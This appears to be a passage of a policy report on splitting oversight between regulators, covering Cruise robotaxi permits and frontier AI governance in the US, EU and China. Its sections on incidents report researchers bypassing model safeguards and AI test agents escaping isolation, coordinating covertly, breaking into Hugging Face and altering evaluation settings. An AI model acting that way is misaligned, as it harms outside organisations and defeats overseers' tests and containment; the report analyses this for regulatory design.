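- **One regulator knows about both defects.** It could sell its silence for up to $10 million, so the government must offer at least that much for an honest report.
- **Two regulators each know about one.** If the other is going to report, each regulator's silence is worth only $2 million. Rewards of $2 million each, or $4 million in all, are enough to keep both honest.

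The saving disappears if the company can bring the two regulators together, because their joint silence is then worth $10 million again. The saving is smaller if either regulator can discover both defects on its own.

The Cruise case offers some practical support for having several regulators, although nobody was paying for silence. City officials who saw the video that afternoon noticed an omission that the DMV had missed, and the DMV said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Having more audiences created more chances to discover the omission. However, the officials who noticed it first had no power to suspend a permit.

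### Where separation falls short

A company can influence two regulators in the same way it influences one. Capture rarely requires a bribe, since regulators may depend on an industry for information, technical staff or future jobs. John Reynolds, a CPUC commissioner at the time of the August vote, had been a managing counsel at Cruise, according to Autoblog's *GM Cruise could be sanctioned for misleading regulator over dragging pedestrian* (2023). He voted for the expansion, as did two commissioners who had not worked there. His background does not prove that he was biased, but it does show that a separate agency can still recruit from the company it oversees.

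Two agencies may also answer to the same politician. California's governor appoints both the CPUC's commissioners and the DMV's director. On October 23, 2023, a political consultant with a contact in the governor's office told Cruise that a suspension was coming. The DMV still suspended Cruise's permits the next morning, but an official with influence over both agencies could undermine the independence that Laffont and Martimort's result depends on.

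Old habits can survive a reorganization. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had some of its predecessor's promotional attitude. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted a safety agency more independent than the one Salazar's reform created, and it blamed a shortage of money and trained inspectors as well as the conflict over revenue. Dividing an agency does not relieve such a shortage and may worsen it, because two offices then compete for the same few engineers. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

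Splitting authorization between two agencies can also hide who failed, because each may be able to show that the failure fell outside its part of the review. When the Atomic Energy Commission approved a reactor, everyone knew which agency to criticize. A single agency with a bad record is an obvious target for reform, which is partly why Congress abolished the commission.

### Making responsibility traceable

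California could keep both agencies and make it easier to find out who knew what and who was supposed to act. The first step would be a single incident file open to every agency with authority over the car. A company would upload its video, vehicle data and written account once, and the file would record when each agency opened them. Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA at 1:40 p.m. on October 3. With a shared file, the DMV could have had it 10 days sooner and the CPUC 16 days sooner.

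According to its activity report, the CPUC already met monthly with the DMV about self-driving cars. Meetings help staff share concerns, but only if someone knows what to mention. The file should also accept reports from firefighters, police and transit agencies, since the company's account may be wrong. The agencies could avoid copying each other's mistakes by each writing down its conclusions before reading the other's. Companies will worry about trade secrets, but the state can restrict what the public sees while letting the regulators share evidence.

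A second rule would require a regulator to state in writing when it relies on the other's judgment. If the CPUC accepts the DMV's judgment on a hazard, its approval would name the hazard and cite the DMV's finding and its date. The DMV would then confirm that it made the finding and state what it had not examined. Similarly, when two US firms audit different parts of one company, the lead auditor can refer to the other firm's work, but its report must make clear how they divided the responsibility.

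In August 2023, a written statement of the CPUC's reliance on the DMV would have had to cite more than the DMV's general authority over driving. For blocked fire engines, the CPUC would have needed a specific DMV finding on how often Cruise's cars caused delays and why that rate was acceptable. If no such finding existed, the commissioners would have learned that before they voted. They probably would not have thought to ask about a person trapped under a car, so written reliance works mainly for hazards that someone has already raised.

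The law should make one agency responsible for hazards that nobody has foreseen. In California the DMV is the better choice because it can restrict or stop the cars immediately, whether or not they carry passengers. It would have to deal with an unassigned hazard until another agency accepted responsibility for it in writing. After a serious crash, it would also have to publish an account of what each agency had approved, relied on and known.

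The DMV would need money and staff to produce this account. It would also have a reason to judge itself leniently when its own approval was in question. In those cases, the state should assign the account to an investigator that issues no permits, like the National Transportation Safety Board in aviation, and ask it to examine the market approval as well as the safety approval.

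## Who can approve or stop a frontier AI model today

Developers do not need a public body's approval to release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union. China requires a safety filing before a developer offers such a model to the public. In all three places, officials can restrict some models or demand information about them, and their powers change as a model moves from the developer's own computers to its customers.

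Suppose a US developer trains a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. For several months, only its own staff use the model, to write code and run experiments. The developer then gives a few outside organizations early access, puts the model on general sale and lets other companies build products with it. The table shows who could do what at each step in December 2026. For China, suppose instead that a Chinese developer has a similar model, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there.

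| Step | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | CAISI may test the model if the developer agrees; a California office receives summaries of the risks | The developer must notify the Commission of a very large model it plans to sell; other powers are in dispute | The rules for public AI services do not apply |
| Early access for partners | The developer may first give the government up to 30 days' access | The AI Office's powers apply if the developer supplies the model in the EU, even for free | The rules apply once the service is open to the public |
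| General sale | No approval; the Commerce Department may require an export licence | No approval; the AI Office may evaluate the model and seek its restriction or recall | The internet regulator must accept a filing; paid online services generally need a telecoms licence |
| Another company's product | Whichever agency regulates that kind of product | A national authority for most products; the AI Office for the model | A local office of the internet regulator registers the product |
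| Serious incident | The developer reports to California, and to New York from January 2027 | The developer reports to the AI Office, which may seek changes | Regulators may order corrections or suspend the service |

### Testing before release

In the United States, CAISI is the main point of contact for developers that want the government to test a model. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and has renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened or removed safeguards, so evaluators can see what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

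CAISI can tell a developer about a danger, but it cannot make the developer fix it. A developer may release a model that did badly in testing, or one that CAISI has never seen.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a second route. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, and it assigned the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The hypothetical model would probably qualify. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

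Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no length for the period between the partners' early access and general sale. It also rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

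The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. It was also unclear whether a participating developer could still share its models with other governments.

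Developers can find it hard to refuse a framework that is legally voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) saw no penalties for staying out of the framework, but warned that developers who did so might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. Developers had a stronger reason to cooperate after June 12, when the Commerce Department forced a model off the market by means outside the framework.

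### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to fewer customers. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

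According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly came after another US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*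 reported that he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says informal negotiation ended both the controls on Anthropic and the pressure on OpenAI.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Using one against an AI model was new, and the department may have lacked the authority to do it.

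When a foreign customer sends a question to Fable 5, the customer receives an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, stay on the company's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau advised that using software remotely was not an export if no source code or technology was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

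The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Export law can treat showing source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It does not treat object code, the form that a computer runs, the same way, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source. By the same reasoning, the article argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

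A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued the department over the controls on June 23. The department withdrew them a week later.

### Testing and blocking are separate powers

CAISI and the export bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, but no rule connects their decisions. A developer can face an export control even after a good result from CAISI, and a bad result does not trigger one. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House committee that the June controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

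A company seeking California's robotaxi permits knows which approval comes first and what it must submit for each. By contrast, an AI developer in June 2026 had no approval to apply for. It could lawfully release a model and learn three days later that it needed a licence, for reasons it had no chance to address beforehand.

Export control is also a poor substitute for a safety approval because it depends on who uses the model. The controls stopped all sales of Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept selling the model to Americans, including Americans who wanted to attack a hospital's computers.

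However, they did apply inside the company. A licence requirement for foreign employees can disrupt a developer's internal use of a model, which CAISI can examine only by agreement. But a developer could have avoided this requirement by giving the work to US citizens, which would not have made the model any safer.

### What the states receive

State laws give officials information about models but no power to refuse them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

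SB 53 also requires large developers to send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. For the hypothetical model, this summary might be the first notice officials get of the danger, months before any sale. But the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, and the office has no power to order the developer to stop using the model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

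New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies, but it will need different specialists to examine a model.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster called this the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which neither CAISI's tests nor the export controls were designed to do.

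### Models and products in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built with them, such as chatbots or tools that sort job applications. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

The AI Office does not approve models before sale. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks themselves. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which they may know before training ends.

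Once a model is on the EU market, the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026.

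The Act treats a model as on the EU market if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Giving European partners free early access would probably count, so a developer could not avoid the AI Office by not charging, the way Zoox avoids California's deployment permits.

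Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the model it runs on. For example, if OpenAI sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. The amendments also gave the office sole authority over AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

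If a German company builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, a German authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. National authorities also supervise some systems that the AI Office would otherwise supervise, including those used in critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices.

The amended rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, set out what happens when both levels have an interest:

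- A national authority that suspects a problem with a system under the AI Office's control can ask the office to act. The office has four months to say whether it will.
- Before the AI Office takes such a system off a national market, it must notify that country's authority.
- If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office can obtain the information for it.

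These rules reduce the risk that each regulator leaves a problem to the other. But the four-month limit applies only to deciding whether to act, so a dangerous system could stay on sale for longer while the AI Office investigates.

Their powers to stop AI products also differ in scale. The German authority can remove the recruitment tool without affecting other products built on the model. If the AI Office had the model withdrawn, the tool would stop working, and so would thousands of other products that might be safe. The AI Office therefore has good reason to use its strongest power rarely.

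Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale, which is the closest the EU comes to advance approval. The amendments make the Commission responsible for arranging these assessments for systems under the AI Office's control, using notified bodies like those that assess medical devices. Most high-risk systems on the Act's list need only the company's own assessment, though some biometric systems need an outside one. The amendments also postponed the main requirements for the listed uses until December 2027.

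### China's filing and licence

China comes closest to dual-key authorization. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, such as general-purpose chatbots, must carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC.

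A provider applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with details of its training data and its test results. Although the law calls this a filing, officials review the application and may test the service before the provider can launch it. The CAC publishes the names of the services it has accepted. A company that builds an app on another company's accepted model usually needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

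The tests focus on the service's answers to users. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, including discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, and content that threatens the political system. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

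The second approval comes from the telecoms regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or its provincial branches. Under rules dating from 2000, a company needs a licence to charge people for online information services, while a free service needs only a filing. The licence mainly concerns the company, which must have, among other conditions, suitable staff and at least 1 million yuan of registered capital to operate in one province, or 10 million to operate nationally. The *Interim Measures* require providers to get any such licence that other laws demand, in addition to meeting the CAC's requirements.

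The two agencies examine different things, and a paid public service generally needs approval from both. The system still differs from California's because the CAC mainly assesses harmful content rather than physical danger. A model could give acceptable answers to all the questions on politics and discrimination and still be able to break into a power company's network.

The *Interim Measures* also do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore use the hypothetical model internally for months without making this filing. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not add an approval requirement for internal use.

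### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them in isolated environments. It was not selling the agents as a service, and Hugging Face was not part of the test.

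METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

According to an OpenAI account quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, five agents also ran commands on the company's research machines on July 19, using other agents' work. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Evaluations are one of the main things a safety regulator would rely on, so agents that can alter them create a problem even if they never reach the internet.

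Anthropic disclosed a similar incident in which one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

None of the US powers described above was well suited to preventing the Hugging Face attack. CAISI could have tested the agents' hacking ability, but a high score would not have shown whether OpenAI's isolated environments were secure. The NSA's framework did not yet exist, and it too concerns a model's abilities before release. Export law deals with foreign access, which was not the problem.

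SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack. Two of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind fits better. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to produce. California could argue that this exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would set up a secret message board. It would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

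Federal criminal law would also be hard to apply. The June executive order told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would have trouble proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

California instead sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". A lawsuit can address conduct that no permit covers, and the threat of being sued gives every developer a reason to improve its containment. But the state could sue only after the attack, and a court may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done.

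### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The European Commission's response has raised the question of internal use most directly. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

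By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' strongest defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that both incidents happened during testing and are therefore outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

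The exemption for activity before release fits much better if the agents were using an unreleased model. A company would struggle to claim it for a test of a model already on sale in the EU. If a developer tests a slightly modified version of a model it already sells, the Commission would have to show that the two are really the same model.

Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which must follow the Act. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face's computers. The Act's definition makes this argument difficult, because it describes a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything there. But it would be odd if the Act applied to a developer that planned a real-world test and not to one that accidentally caused a real-world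 attack.

It would be safer for the Commission to base its argument on the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU, which the companies must assess for risks and keep secure. If the same weak containment could affect one of those models, the Commission can ask about it and require improvements without calling the escape itself a violation. This would probably give it access to most of the evidence about the escapes, but would not clearly allow a fine for what an unreleased model did.

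Article 2(8) still requires exempt research to follow other EU laws, so data protection rules, for example, would apply if the agents had obtained Europeans' personal information. But those laws deal with particular harms and do not give a safety regulator the job of checking a developer's containment before it starts a dangerous test.

California requires companies to get a DMV permit before they test self-driving cars on public roads. A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI because a developer may run thousands of tests a day, too many for a regulator to review individually. The regulator could instead approve the isolated test environment and the conditions for using it, and require new approval only when the developer wanted to test more capable agents or connect them to outside systems.

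## Whether frontier AI oversight should be split between two regulators

None of the main US proposals for frontier AI would create dual-key authorization. They differ on who should test a model and whether anyone should be able to stop its release, and most would let the states and existing regulators oversee the sale of individual products.

### Licences for training and deployment

Earlier proposals included two approvals, both concerned with safety. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop one. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a fuller design, in which a company would need approval before a very large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

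Like the DMV's testing and deployment permits, these licences are stages of a single safety review. A training licence has the advantage of coming before any internal use. However, the regulator could not yet test the model, so it would have to judge the developer's plans, security and smaller models.

### An industry body with a federal supervisor

By mid-2026 the favourite template for overseeing frontier AI was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.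 Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States, which would give the body something close to the power to approve models for safety.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The SEC has more experience supervising industry bodies than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. The SEC could check that the new regulator followed its own procedures, but would struggle to tell whether the regulator had passed a model it should have failed.

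Thomas would put the supervisor in the Commerce Department instead and build it around CAISI's testers. The industry body would write the rules and examine developers, and even models for internal use would have to pass its tests. The supervisor could veto the industry body's rules, punish it for failing to enforce them, and act against developers directly. Both bodies could therefore act against the same model, but a developer would need only one approval.

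Nguyen and colleagues worry about a body like FINRA because AI companies would pay for it. They compare it to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the firms whose debt they rated. Under their proposal, money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", AI companies would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This division of work would still produce a single judgment about safety, but companies would have less influence over it.

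### A required test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that such a test "is not really a gate". Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough to discipline developers over ordinary problems, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

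As Khan acknowledges, OpenAI's design has the advantage of preventing a single government office from deciding which models the public may use. An office with that power could abuse it or be too cautious. About a week later, Anthropic proposed the opposite, a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would also give the government a veto but would limit its use. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, federal officials would set minimum standards and examine whether each developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually do much of the work of checking that developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether the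 frameworks are good enough.

In an emergency, named senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. ARI's blueprint would allow either one agency or several to do this work, so oversight could be split, but all the agencies would deal with severe risks rather than products. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders to require independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment.

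### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

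Outside such an emergency, a developer would not need anyone's permission to release a model. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the sudden export controls of June 2026, unless officials gave a different reason for new controls.

The FRONTIER Act would create a division similar to the one in nuclear power. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk, but they could still protect minors and regulate how people use and deploy models. A state could ban a tutoring service that harmed children. But if it banned the service because the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, the developer would probably argue that the state was regulating a federal subject.

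In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The drafting also needs work, since a single line in the definitions creates the post responsible for writing the rules and licensing the verifiers (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*).

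On November 19 three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger protections, so a state might be able to require its own safety approval on top of the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act seems designed to prevent this. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for advice on the text.

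Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in court. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, they had published no text, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a weaker power that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

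The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on an AI bill in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

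| Design | Who tests the model | Who can block it | Who governs the sale of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A regulator judges experiments on the model | The regulator, before training and before deployment | No separate approval |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, once its review becomes compulsory | No separate approval |
| Treasury plan, as reported | A FINRA-style regulator | Details unpublished | Details unpublished |
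| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | States, outside frontier safety |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Senior officials, with a court's approval after 72 hours | States and existing regulators |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with private verifiers for the largest | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risks | States and existing regulators |
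| SAFE AI Act outline | Developers, with an outside check | The government, in an emergency | States could add rules |
| Senate talks | In dispute | The government, subject to a court challenge | Unsettled |

### The case for a second regulator

Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes biologists, secure computers and classified information, while deciding whether a tutoring service suits ten-year-olds takes people who know about children and schools. An agency built for the first job is likely to do the second badly or neglect it. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves privacy, discrimination and fraud out of its definition of safety. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only the risks that companies and security agencies fear.

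The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate safety questions from market questions. Under the Act, private verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Those benefits depend on who will use the model and for what. A verifier's hacking experts have no special ability to estimate the value of an AI tutor or a tool for doctors, so a regulator that knew the products could help estimate the benefits.

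A market regulator could also collect evidence that laboratory tests do not produce, including complaints, attempts at misuse, and what happens when a business connects a model to its own computers. A safeguard that held during CAISI's tests might fail in that setting. If the market regulator had to share this evidence with the safety regulator, it could correct a mistaken safety approval without testing the model's hacking ability itself.

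A general market regulator could not review every product. If developers and their customers launched 5,000 products a year and each took one person ten working days to check, the reviews would occupy about 230 people full-time. Most would be reviews of harmless products. A second approval is practical only for a short list of uses, such as medical advice or services for children, and existing regulators already know a good deal about some of these uses.

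Supporters of a split also want to keep the testers away from commercial pressure. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and has traditionally promoted American industry, so its leaders may not welcome a finding that delays a major product. Moving the testers elsewhere would reduce that conflict without requiring a second approval, but it would not free them from political pressure because, as Thomas notes, the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A private board or a state regulator would be harder for the president to control, which is a reason to divide oversight between federal and state authorities rather than between two federal offices.

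### The case against

The simplest objection is that a model can do serious harm before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A thief could also copy an unreleased model and use it without market approval. This objection defeats a regime that requires both approvals only before a sale, but it does not rule out one that requires safety approval before internal use and market approval later.

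Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Even if CAISI spent all of that on engineers, it could hire only 100, or four for each of ARI's five areas of risk at each of five developers. If two agencies split those engineers evenly and both ran the full set of tests, each would have two per area at each developer.

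The shortage matters less if the second agency looks only at uses, because it would mostly hire different people. Khan argues that, with about five frontier developers, the government could test the models itself instead of waiting for an industry of private verifiers to develop. Security is another reason to have fewer testers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Giving a second agency the same access would create another target.

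Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, doubts that drug-style approval suits frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell point out that a regulator would first have to define the product, which is easier for a pill than for a model that other companies adapt. The possible harms are also so uncertain that a regulator may not know what to test for. These harms can spread to people who never used the model, and several companies may each contribute to them.

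These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's procedures, but they apply less strongly to a limited approval. A regulator doesn't need to foresee every harm to test whether a model can break into a typical company network, and it can add tests after an unexpected incident. Carpenter and Ezell themselves think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI rules could solve some of these problems. The division of responsibility among companies is a harder problem, and a second regulator could make it worse unless the law said which agency was responsible for each part.

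Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model's safety depends largely on the setting in which it is used. For example, a model that helps write a phishing email may receive only a request for a persuasive marketing email, because the harmful part is in the link or attachment that the recipient is tricked into opening. Email filters may therefore protect people better than a model that tries to work out what its user intends. On this view, approving a model does little to show whether people will be safe.

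Their argument supports regulating uses, but testing models can still be useful. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see many requests at once, so it may recognise an attack even when each message looks innocent. Some abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, are also dangerous in so many settings that a regulator should know about them in advance. Those settings include the developer's own computers, so a regulator could approve a model for use only in an isolated environment.

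In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose making the developer the main object of regulation. The rules would apply to a company based on something like its spending on AI research, regardless of the size of any particular model. The regulator could then examine the company's security, internal use and research practices together. This approach avoids arguments about what counts as a new model and spares small companies from the rules.

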